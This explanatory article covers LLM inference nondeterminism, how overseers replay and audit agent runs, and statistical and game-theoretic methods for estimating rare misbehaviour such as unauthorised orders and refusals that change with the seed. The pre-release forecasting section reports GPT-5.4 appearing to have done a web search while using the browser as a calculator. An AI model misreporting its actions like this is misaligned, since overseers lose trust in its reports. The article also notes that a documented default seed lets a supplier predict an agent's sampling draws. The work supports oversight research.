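The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, which gives near-ties many more chances to occur. The standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems, because the competition has only 30. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32.

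The texts varied far more than the scores. On those 500 problems, more than 90 per cent of the model's answers differed somewhere between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. A stable average score therefore doesn't guarantee that an overseer who replays one run of a purchasing agent will see it place the same order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) points out that model evaluations, AI systems that judge other models' answers, and regression tests for software also rely on the assumption that greedy decoding gives the same text every time.

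Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged. Both methods reduce rounding errors, but the order of addition can still vary, so changed tokens are rare but still possible.

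### Batch-invariant kernels

A seed fixes the random numbers but not the logits. Hydari and Iqbal treat fixing the logits as a separate task, handled by deterministic kernels and batch-invariant serving. A batch-invariant kernel adds each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. In the example with two cores, it would always compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*), even when splitting the sum brings no benefit.

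Attention takes more care because the amount of earlier text keeps growing. A typical kernel divides the text evenly into as many pieces as are needed to keep the chip busy, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. He and colleagues instead fix the size of the pieces, so that 1,000 tokens become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The boundaries then stay in the same places however many tokens the server is processing.

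Deterministic inference is slower because the kernel can no longer use the fastest division of work for each batch. Horace He and colleagues timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3 8B. The standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds, their first deterministic version took 55, and their second, with a better attention kernel, took 42.

SGLang, another open-source program for serving models, built these kernels into a deterministic mode within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), an account by SGLang's developers, reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent and compares it with 61.5 per cent for He's version (from 26 to 42 seconds). But the workloads differed. LMSYS used 256 requests with much longer prompts and answers and, as *Same Request, Different Answer* points out, switched off the reuse of stored results during the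 speed tests. In LMSYS's determinism tests, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while deterministic mode always produced one.

SGLang's deterministic mode now works with more types of chip and attention kernel than it did at launch. According to its documentation, the mode uses a seed of 42 unless a request supplies its own. If an operator turns the mode on to make audits easier and keeps that default, anyone who reads the documentation can learn the seed. If the purchasing agent ran this way on an open-weight model, a supplier who could reconstruct its context would need no secret information to compute the draw.

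vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for a similar mode in vLLM, still describes it as a beta version. The mode needs an Nvidia GPU with a compute capability (Nvidia's number for a chip's generation) of at least 8.0, one of three types of AMD Instinct GPU, or an Intel chip that supports the Triton programming language. It doesn't yet cover models with certain layer sizes when several chips share the work, although none of the models that the developers have tested is affected.

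Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested both modes by comparing complete sets of logits, bit by bit, while changing the batch, the size of the pieces in which the server read the prompt, and the use of stored results. They also checked whether the model computed the same logits when it wrote a text token by token as when it read the finished text all at once. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes failed some comparisons of every kind. In one vLLM configuration, 193 of 296 batch comparisons matched, but only 5 of 384 comparisons between writing and reading matched.

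That last failure affects replays directly. The quick check that Karvonen and colleagues used feeds the whole recorded output into the network at once, whereas the provider's model generated it one token at a time. The logits may therefore differ slightly even in a deterministic mode. However, Qin and colleagues compared logits, not tokens, and most small differences in logits leave the token unchanged. vLLM's list of tested models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3, so an overseer should test the model in question before relying on the mode.

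Qin and colleagues also built a serving program, Vosti, and used software to check a proof that it gives the same logits in all these situations, assuming that the compiler and the chip work correctly. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and so far runs on only one GPU. Determinism also doesn't guarantee correctness, since, as Qin and colleagues observe, a program that always returned zeros would be deterministic.

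### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's mode generated up to 74 per cent fewer tokens per second on large models. Their own system, CoRun, uses the fast kernels but keeps the batch size constant. It reads each prompt separately, then generates answers in a batch of 256 places, filling unused places with dummy tokens. Most standard kernels give a request the same result in any place in the batch if the batch size does not change. CoRun was 15 to 324 per cent faster than vLLM's mode.

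CoRun suits busy servers. With a single active request, it became slower than vLLM's mode once the batch had more than 64 places, because nearly all of the work was on dummy tokens. Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical argument that the output is deterministic, but they tested it on only 32 prompts per model, with at most 8 tokens per answer. Answers that short would not have shown a divergence like the one in the texts about Feynman, which began at token 103.

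LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, lets the server run normally and corrects the result afterwards. For a request that needs a reproducible answer, it works in three steps:

1. The server generates a group of tokens, for example 64, in whatever batch is convenient, but doesn't send them yet.
2. It recomputes the whole group in a batch of fixed size, which is quick because the model can read many tokens at once.
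3. If the two versions match, it sends the tokens. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first difference, takes the next one from the recomputed version, discards the rest and continues from there.

The main advantage of LLM-42 is that reproducible requests barely slow the ordinary ones. With 11 requests running at once, SGLang generated 931 tokens a second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415. With LLM-42, the rate was 911. When every request needed a deterministic answer, LLM-42 regenerated between 0 and 11 per cent of the tokens, depending on the workload. A company could therefore require reproducible runs only for its purchasing agent and run its other models normally.

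*EigenAI* uses a single GPU type, exact versions of the drivers and libraries, and kernels with a set order of addition. It reports that these kernels reach 95 to 98 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's standard ones. Its 10,000 matching runs show that this works on one type of chip. No hashes matched between the A100 and the H100, but the hashes cover the logits as well as the text, so this doesn't show how often the text itself changed. *EigenAI* also attributes some mismatches during testing to faulty memory, a problem addressed by turning on the chips' error correction.

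Cankaya argues that a provider can leave its kernels unchanged and record what determined the order of addition. Besides the weights, the record covers the GPU model, the software versions, how the model is divided among chips, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the provider needs to log just one extra whole number per step. If the server processes some prompts while generating answers to others, the record must also include the length and status of each request. An overseer can then rebuild a batch of the same shape and get the same logits.

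The overseer may not need the same chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one of the two main parts of a layer in Qwen3 4B, it reproduced every intermediate number that four types of GPU produced. For the other part, attention, it reproduced all 71 million numbers in a test with 4,000 tokens. Imitating a GPU this way is far slower than using one, so it is practical for checking a sample of runs but not all of them.

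### What remains when the seed is fixed

All these remedies need the provider's cooperation. Where the provider doesn't use them, an overseer can still describe how much variation to expect. Rinberg and colleagues define the fixed-seed posterior for this purpose. They treat the probabilities that the model computes for a context *x* as slightly random, because the state of the machine varies from run to run. The fixed-seed posterior is the chance that a token *t* comes out when the seed σ stays the same and only these small differences vary:

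*P*(*t* | σ) = Pr[ Sample(*p*, σ) = *t* ], with *p* drawn from the range of probabilities that the machine may compute for *x*

Suppose rounding makes the purchasing agent's probability of accepting vary between 0.64 and 0.69. If the seed gives a *u* of 0.30, the agent accepts in every run, so the fixed-seed posterior for "accept" is 1. If *u* is 0.67, the answer depends on the machine. If the probability of accepting exceeds 0.67 in a fifth of all runs, the fixed-seed posterior is 0.2 for "accept" and 0.8 for "negotiate". The policy's own probability of accepting, which describes what the agent does over many seeds, is 0.665 in both cases. The fixed-seed posterior describes what is left to chance once the seed is known.

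Rinberg and colleagues measured this remaining variation in a commercial service by sending OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. They arranged the answers as a tree in which answers share a path until they differ. About 95 per cent of the points in the tree had only one next token, about 5 per cent had two, and 0.2 per cent had more than two. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine with vLLM, 99.8 per cent of the points had only one next token.

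These percentages make the service look more predictable than it is. Once a text differs from all the others, every later point in it has only one observed continuation, so long unique endings raise the share of points without a branch. The experiment also used a single prompt, and the two figures come from different models, which makes the gap between them only a rough measure of the variation that server load adds. Still, the small number of branching points fits the explanation that near-ties cause them.

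### Telling hardware noise from a wrong seed or setting

When a replay doesn't match the record, the overseer has to decide whether rounding explains the difference. The best preparation is to measure the replay machine's noise. The overseer first runs some test prompts repeatedly at a temperature of 0, one at a time and without reusing stored results, so that neither the seed nor the server load affects the output. If those runs differ, the likely causes are atomic adds or faulty memory. Repeating the prompts in batches of different sizes then shows how far the logits normally move and how often a token changes.

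The next step is to feed the recorded tokens into the model, as Karvonen and colleagues did, and to compare the choice at each position. Different faults leave different patterns:

| Cause | Logits, if the provider recorded them | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size or stored results | Very small differences | Rare mismatches, all at near-ties |
| Another GPU type or software version | Small differences at most positions | More mismatches, still mainly at near-ties |
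| Wrong seed or position counter | No differences beyond the usual noise | Mismatches wherever the model was uncertain, near-tie or not |
| Wrong temperature | No differences beyond the usual noise | Recorded tokens are too often the likely ones, or too often the unlikely ones |
| Wrong weights or number format | Larger differences throughout | Mismatches even where the choice was not close |

Cankaya's measurements help estimate the size of the differences in the logits. The number format had the largest effect, followed by the attention kernel and the GPU type, while batch size had one of the smallest. Large changes to Nvidia's software libraries altered the network's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent.

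The share of matching tokens can mislead an overseer who looks at nothing else. When a model gives one token a 99 per cent probability, two unrelated seeds agree 98 per cent of the time. A replay with the wrong seed can therefore match most of a predictable text, such as a standard contract clause, and the useful evidence comes from the few positions where more than one token was likely. Token-DiFR, the scoring method of Karvonen and colleagues, builds on this by measuring how close each recorded token came to being selected.

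If the agent answers in a single word, the overseer has only one position to examine, but can still calculate how large an error would explain a mismatch. Suppose the log records that the purchasing agent accepted, while the replay with the inverse probability transform gives "negotiate". With a *u* of 0.67, an increase of 0.02 in the logit for "accept" would change the answer, and BF16 rounding can easily produce that. With a *u* of 0.90, the logit would have to rise by about 1.5, which is twelve times the shift in the example of "know" and "have", so the overseer should suspect the seed, the settings or the log itself.

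## Estimating behaviour when the seed stays secret

Replaying a run requires its seed. A supplier negotiating with the purchasing agent will rarely get it, and an overseer testing the agent before release can't, because the seeds of future runs don't exist yet. Both can still compute the probability of each possible next token, but not which one the agent will sample. They can also run their own copy of the agent with other seeds as often as they like.

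### One text and one kind of behaviour

The probability of one exact text is the product of its token probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in the context:

*P*(*y*₁ … *y*ₘ | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) · *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · … · *p*(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₘ₋₁)

If the four tokens in the reply "We accept your terms" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the agent gives exactly that reply with probability 0.216. The calculation takes a single pass through the network.

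An overseer usually cares about a kind of behaviour, such as accepting in any words or placing an unauthorised order. Its probability is a sum over all possible texts:

*P*(behaviour | *x*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*) · *h*(*y*)

Here *h*(*y*) is 1 if the text *y* shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. There are far too many texts to go through, and a person or another model would have to judge each one. Adding up the probabilities of the acceptances the overseer can think of gives only a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, conclude that sampling is the only practical way to learn about the whole range of outputs.

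### Entropy

Entropy measures how much the seed hides from someone who knows the odds:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. The purchasing agent's three options have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which contribute 0.39, 0.50 and 0.31 bits, for a total of about 1.2 bits. The best guess is always "accept", which is right 66.5 per cent of the time.

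If the agent made a hundred such choices independently, their total entropy would be 120 bits. The most likely sequence would still be "accept" every time, but its probability would be 0.665¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10¹⁸.

Chat models are usually more predictable than this. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) convert entropy, *H*, into an effective number of choices per token, 2 to the power *H*, so 1.2 bits equals 2.3 choices. They sampled 50 texts per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, since an exact calculation would need every possible beginning of every text. Alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, reduced the number of choices by a factor of two to five, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. A hundred tokens with 1.2 choices each have an entropy of about 26 bits, the same as a random pick from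 80 million equally likely texts.

Much of this uncertainty may be about wording rather than actions. If an agent accepts with probability 0.7, its choice between two actions has 0.88 bits of entropy, however many ways it could explain that choice. The formula assumes truly random numbers, but a 32-bit seed can lead to at most 4.3 billion texts, so someone with enough computing power to try every seed faces at most 32 bits of uncertainty.

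### Sampling error and the rule of three

To estimate a rate, the overseer runs the agent *n* times with fresh seeds and divides the number of runs that show the behaviour by *n*. The standard error, the typical distance between this estimate and the true rate *p*, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the true rate is 0.7, about 95 per cent of 1,000-run tests give an estimate between 0.67 and 0.73.

Rare behaviours take far more runs to measure. If an agent places an unauthorised order once in 10,000 runs on average, as in the earlier example, the probability that 3,000 test runs are all clean is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74 per cent, so the overseer will probably see nothing wrong. Yet a million uses will produce about 100 unauthorised orders. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) likewise multiplies the number of queries by the failure probability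 from testing to get expected incidents. Measuring the agent's rate with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value would take about a million runs.

A clean test limits how high the rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, all *n* runs are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs the bound is 1 in 1,000, which would still allow 1,000 unauthorised orders in a million uses. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs.

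Scholten and colleagues use an exact version, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also works when the test finds the behaviour. One unauthorised order in 3,000 runs would raise the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

These bounds hold only for the prompts, or mix of prompts, tested. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model paraphrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 per cent with the worst paraphrase. An overseer could therefore have seen thousands of harmless answers to the original and learned almost nothing about the risk from the paraphrase.

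### Forecasting rare behaviours

An overseer who has the weights can save samples by deliberately making the behaviour more common. In importance sampling, the overseer draws *k* texts from an altered model *q* and weights each by how likely it is under the original model:

estimate = (1/*k*) Σ [*P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*) / *q*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)] · *h*(*y*ᵢ)

Suppose an altered purchasing agent places unauthorised orders in 50 of 500 runs, and the average weight of those 50 runs is 0.001. The estimate for the original agent is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the overseer had run the original agent 500 times instead, they would have had only a 5 per cent chance of seeing any unauthorised orders.

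*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applied importance sampling to the choice of prompt, while Angell and colleagues apply it to the model's answers. They sample from an altered model, made by adding a vector to the network's internal values that pushes it towards harmful answers. On five open-weight models, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The evidence is thinnest for the rarest behaviours, because an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 turns up on average only once in 10,000 samples, and the comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers. The experiments also didn't include models that reason before answering or conversations with several turns.

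Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how a model will behave across many more prompts than a developer can test. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in a thousand has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. They assume that it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.25 and then 1.69, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would have a probability of about 2 per cent.

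If each prompt gets one answer, the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once is 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt *i*. This can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether to worry, but too coarse for setting an exact limit. In most of the tests, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but misses other wordings. In all of them, they assumed that future prompts would resemble the tested ones.

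In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) instead start from real conversations with an existing model, generate the next answer with an unreleased one, and count the misbehaviour. Each answer is sampled afresh, so the count reflects chance in both the prompts and the sampling. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Most predictions came within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, and predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It had an advantage mainly where rates changed by at least half.

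Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 when predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test system and the production system, and suspect the sampling software in particular. Knowing the weights was therefore not enough for even the model's own developer to predict this rate accurately. The size of the simulation also limits what it can detect, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

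Other recent methods use greedy decoding and measure only how often a rare prompt comes up. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a rare event into steps. For example, four steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give 1 in 10,000. They estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. They generated the prompts from a mathematical distribution over tokens, and they warn against reading the results as real-world rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events as rare as one in a billion in small models. Methods that searched for triggering texts often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an overseer may prefer a method that tends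 to overestimate catastrophic risks.

### How often refusals change with the seed

Repeated tests often study whether models refuse harmful requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 answers. Another model classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model tested, between 18 and 28 per cent of prompts got more than one classification across the 20 runs. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose classification changed when only the seed changed.

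| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so the changes at a temperature of 0 must come from hardware noise or the judge. Larsen found both. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical texts for only 17.6 per cent of prompts, and in nine cases the judge gave identical texts different verdicts. Many changes were between refusing and partly complying. Counting partial answers as refusals cut the average share of prompts with changing results across all 20 runs from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent. Results for copyright requests were by far the least stable, while those for requests about self-harm hardly varied.

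A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from five runs 98.7 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0 and 90.3 per cent at 1. Larsen therefore recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures. But a majority verdict is the wrong measure for rare failures. If a model complies once in a hundred attempts, five runs will miss the failure 95 per cent of the time, and the majority will almost always be a refusal.

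Answers can vary more without failing more often. Broadwater tested four models on about 90 safety prompts, with 100 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. As the temperature rose, the average failure rate barely changed for three of the models and fell from about 8 to 3 per cent for the fourth, GPT-OSS 20B. Larsen's models also complied least often at a temperature of 1. A higher temperature can make individual answers less predictable without changing the average failure rate, if some prompts become riskier and others safer.

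### What a test at temperature 0 measures

Testers often choose a temperature of 0 to make results easier to repeat. But the temperature is part of the policy, so an agent deployed at 1 has a different policy from the one they tested. If an agent gives a one-word answer and accepts with probability 0.7 at a temperature of 1, it always accepts at 0. Testing at 0 can even produce the action that is less common at 1. Suppose the agent starts its reasoning with one of three words, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1, and only the first leads it to accept. It declines 60 per cent of the time at 1, but always accepts at 0 because it always picks the most likely word.

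Angell and colleagues measured the difference with 313 harmful requests. They took one greedy answer to each request, then 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1, and counted the requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
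| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the model that judged the answers could explain part of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. The much lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge made mistakes less often than that, at least on their answers.

The same problem affects unlearning, or training a model to forget particular information. Scholten and colleagues found that models that seemed to have forgotten the information under greedy decoding revealed much of it when sampled. *Leak@k* (2025) notes that most unlearning tests still use greedy decoding. On ordinary ability tests, greedy decoding more often overstates than understates how well a model does when sampled. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, a 2024 comparison of the two methods, found that greedy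 answers beat the average sampled answer on most benchmarks.

A temperature of 0 is the right choice for testing an agent that will run at 0, but some models don't allow it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 33 models that reject or ignore the temperature setting, and a further 25 that accept no seed. If a model in the first group gives a wrong answer, the cause could be a stable fault or an unlucky draw, and a tester has to repeat the question to find out which.

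## Deciding whether the odds are enough or the draw is needed

An overseer can estimate how often an agent misbehaves, and a supplier with a copy of the purchasing agent can estimate how often it accepts. Whether those odds are enough depends on what each plans to do, and on whether the agent's owner can change the agent in response.

Against a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors at random, only knowing the draw helps an opponent. Suppose instead that the owner has three robots, each of which always plays the same move, and picks one at random before the game. An opponent who inspects the chosen robot learns its odds, which are 100 per cent for one move, and wins every game. Kovařík and colleagues use this example in their 2024 paper to show that learning an agent's policy exposes any random choice the owner made in selecting it, but not the random choices the agent has yet to make. If a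 company picks one of two hidden instructions for its purchasing agent by lot each morning, anyone who sees the whole context can read which one was picked, but still can't see the random numbers used in sampling.

### A trust game with a visible draw

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies perfect prediction, in which one player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, including the result of any random draw. The other player either cannot tell that it has been simulated or cannot act on that knowledge.

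The 2024 paper illustrates this with a loan. Alice can lend Bob 100,000 dollars, which Bob's robot can invest at a profit of 40,000 dollars. The robot either cooperates, in which case Alice and Bob split the profit, or defects and takes Alice's money. Predicting the robot costs Alice 2,000 dollars. The table gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's, in thousands of dollars.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
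|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice learns the draw, then decides | 18, 20 | −2, 0 |

Without the last row, Bob does better with a robot that defects whenever Alice trusts it. Alice expects this and walks out, so both get nothing.

With the last row, Alice cannot simulate every time. If she did, Bob would always send a cooperative robot, and she could save 2 by trusting it blindly. Bob would then switch to a robot that defects. So in the equilibrium where they do business, each randomises at the rate that leaves the other indifferent.

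Let *d* be the probability that the robot defects. Alice's expected payoffs are:

trusting blindly: 20(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 20 − 120*d*

simulating: 20(1 − *d*) − 2 = 18 − 20*d*

Alice's expected payoffs from simulating and from trusting blindly are equal when *d*, the probability that the robot defects, is 0.02. Let *s* be the probability that Alice simulates. A cooperative robot earns Bob 20 whether or not she simulates, while a defecting robot earns him 100 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. Bob is indifferent between the two robots when 100(1 − *s*) = 20, so *s* is 0.8. Alice's expected payoff is then 17.6 and Bob's is 20. Alice loses her money only when the robot defects and she hasn't simulated it, which happens in 0.4 per cent of games.

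If the cost of prediction falls from 2 to 1, Alice still simulates 80 per cent of the time, because that rate depends only on Bob's payoffs, but the robot defects half as often. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) prove that this pattern is general, except at a finite number of costs, where the equilibrium jumps. In their version of the loan, prediction costs 7 and the robot defects 7 per cent of the time.

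They also prove that, in every "generalised trust game", predicting the draw creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if the prediction takes few enough resources. In these games, both players would gain if the predicted player could commit in advance to a definite action. The proof excludes some games with ties, and the players may not reach the better equilibrium. In the loan game, Alice may still walk out without predicting the draw if she expects the robot to defect at least 90 per cent of the time. Bob then has no reason to change the robot.

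### The same game with only the odds visible

Now suppose the 2,000 dollars buys Alice only the robot's odds. Alice is then in the same position as a lender who has an agent's weights and settings but not its seed.

Bob could send a robot that always cooperates, but one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time would serve him better. Alice would still trust it, because her expected payoff would be 18.8. The same reasoning applies at 98 per cent and below. If *q* is the probability of cooperation, Alice's payoff from trusting is

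20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 120*q* − 100

At 85 per cent, Alice's expected gain is 2, which just covers the cost of looking. Bob can go lower still, because Alice has already spent the 2 by the time she decides, so she will trust any robot that gives her an expected gain above zero. The limit is 100/120, or about 83.3 per cent. At that limit Bob expects 33.3, compared with 20 from a fully cooperative robot.

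Alice can foresee this. If she looks, she finds either a robot that leaves her with nothing or one so bad that she walks out. Either way she loses 2, so she doesn't look. Once Bob knows that, a robot that always defects is at least as good for him as any other, and Alice walks out. Both get 0, as they would if the robot's code were secret.

The problem would remain even if Bob published the odds for free. His best robot would still cooperate 83.3 per cent of the time, and he would gain 33.3 on average while Alice gained nothing. Seeing the draw protects Alice because a single draw is either cooperation or defection, so Bob can't substitute a slightly worse version of cooperation.

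This argument assumes that Alice always takes the best action once she knows the odds. A regulator can be in a stronger position because it can bind itself to a published rule. Suppose a rule forces Alice to reject any robot she finds to cooperate less than 95 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, there is an equilibrium in which Bob usually sends a robot that cooperates 95 per cent of the time, but 2 per cent of the time sends one that always defects. Alice inspects the robot 76 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts it without inspecting. Her expected payoff is 11.7 and Bob's is 24. The rule works only if Alice would reject a robot that cooperates 94 per cent of the time, even though she would gain by accepting it after inspecting it.

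### Partial trust

Kovařík and colleagues make knowing the odds useful again by giving Alice a third option, partial trust, in which she registers her business where taxes are higher but banks are safer. If Bob, the robot, then cooperates, each side gains 10. If he defects, she loses 25 and he gains 25. Bob cannot tell whether she has chosen full or partial trust.

For a robot that cooperates with probability *q*, Alice expects:

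full trust: 120*q* − 100

partial trust: 10*q* − 25(1 − *q*) = 35*q* − 25

Full trust is better when 85*q* is more than 75, which means *q* must be above 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent. If Bob goes just below that, Alice moves to partial trust and his expected payoff drops from 29.4 to about 11.8. He therefore stops at 88.2 per cent, where Alice still expects 5.9, which is more than what she loses by looking.

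The paper's general formulas give the rest of the equilibrium. Bob sends the 88.2 per cent robot 92 per cent of the time and a robot that always defects the remaining 8 per cent. Alice looks 31 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses partial trust without looking. When she looks, she gives full trust to the better robot and walks out on the one that always defects.

| Payoffs to Alice and Bob | She can learn nothing | She can learn the odds | She can learn the draw |
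|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust or none | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 17.6, 20 |
| Partial trust also possible | 0, 0 | 3.4, 17.2 | 17.6, 20 |

The entries above zero are for the equilibria with simulation, and in each case walking out is also an equilibrium. Learning the odds gives Alice about a fifth of the gain she gets from learning the draw. Her gain from the odds disappears once looking takes about 4.8 off her payoff, compared with 16.7 for the draw.

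Two percentages in the paper are slightly off. It gives 100/120 as 83.5 per cent and the partial-trust threshold as 88.3 per cent. The fraction printed for that threshold, (100 − 25)/(20 − 10), is also wrong, since it equals 7.5. Its denominator should be the sum of the two differences, 75 + 10. The 2025 conference version by Kovařík and colleagues has the same errors, which do not affect the conclusions.

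### Which games benefit from the odds

The 2024 paper generalises both results. Its negative result is that learning the odds never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if the agent sees the other player's action before choosing its own. The theorem assumes that the agent never picks a response when another would be better for both players. It covers the first loan game because the robot's choice matters only after Alice has trusted it.

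The partial-trust game shows why it matters what the agent can see. If the robot could see how far Alice trusted it, Bob could program it to defect on all partial trust and to cooperate 83.3 per cent of the time under full trust. Every option would then leave Alice with zero or less. A language model agent can often see how far it is trusted, because the other side's offer is in its context. A purchasing agent that reads "credit limit: 5,000 dollars" before it decides whether to pay can have different odds of paying for each limit.

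The odds help in games with graded trust if the agent has two actions, Alice can walk out, and more trust raises both players' gains from cooperation but also Alice's possible loss. The agent's owner must also gain enough from cooperation under full trust, and some partial option must offer Alice a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust does. In the example, the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. Lending half the money would not help, because it halves both the gain and the loss. Alice would be indifferent between full trust, half trust and walking out when the chance of cooperation is 83.3 per cent, and Bob could lower the chance to that level.

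The odds can also help players who have to coordinate. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and the robot each pick one of two places to do business, or stay at home for a payoff of 1. If they go to different places, they get nothing. If they meet, they play a trust game in which Alice can walk out with 9 or 10, depending on the place, but Bob then loses 99. Without simulation, both stay at home. If Alice can pay 2 to learn the odds, she also learns where the robot is going. In one equilibrium, the robot then goes to her preferred place 78 per cent of the time and to Bob's the rest, and the expected payoffs are 7.8 for Alice and 21.7 for Bob.

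For this to hold, Alice has to look 129 times in 130. The paper's appendix gives 129 in 259, apparently because it treats the fraction 129/130 as the ratio 129:130. At that rate Bob would never send the robot to his own preferred place, and Alice would have no reason to look. The theorem still holds after the correction. It requires that the two players prefer different places and that Bob suffers enough when Alice walks out.

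Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether knowing the odds helps is NP-hard, whether "help" means a better equilibrium for both players, for one of them, or for their total payoff. Unless P equals NP, no efficient procedure can decide this for every game. The difficulty arises in the worst case for large games, and the examples above take only a few lines of algebra. Predicting the draw is also hard to analyse in general, but the 2023 paper gives a fast method for games without coincidental ties in the payoffs. When the payoff given up to make the prediction is small enough, the method finds every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

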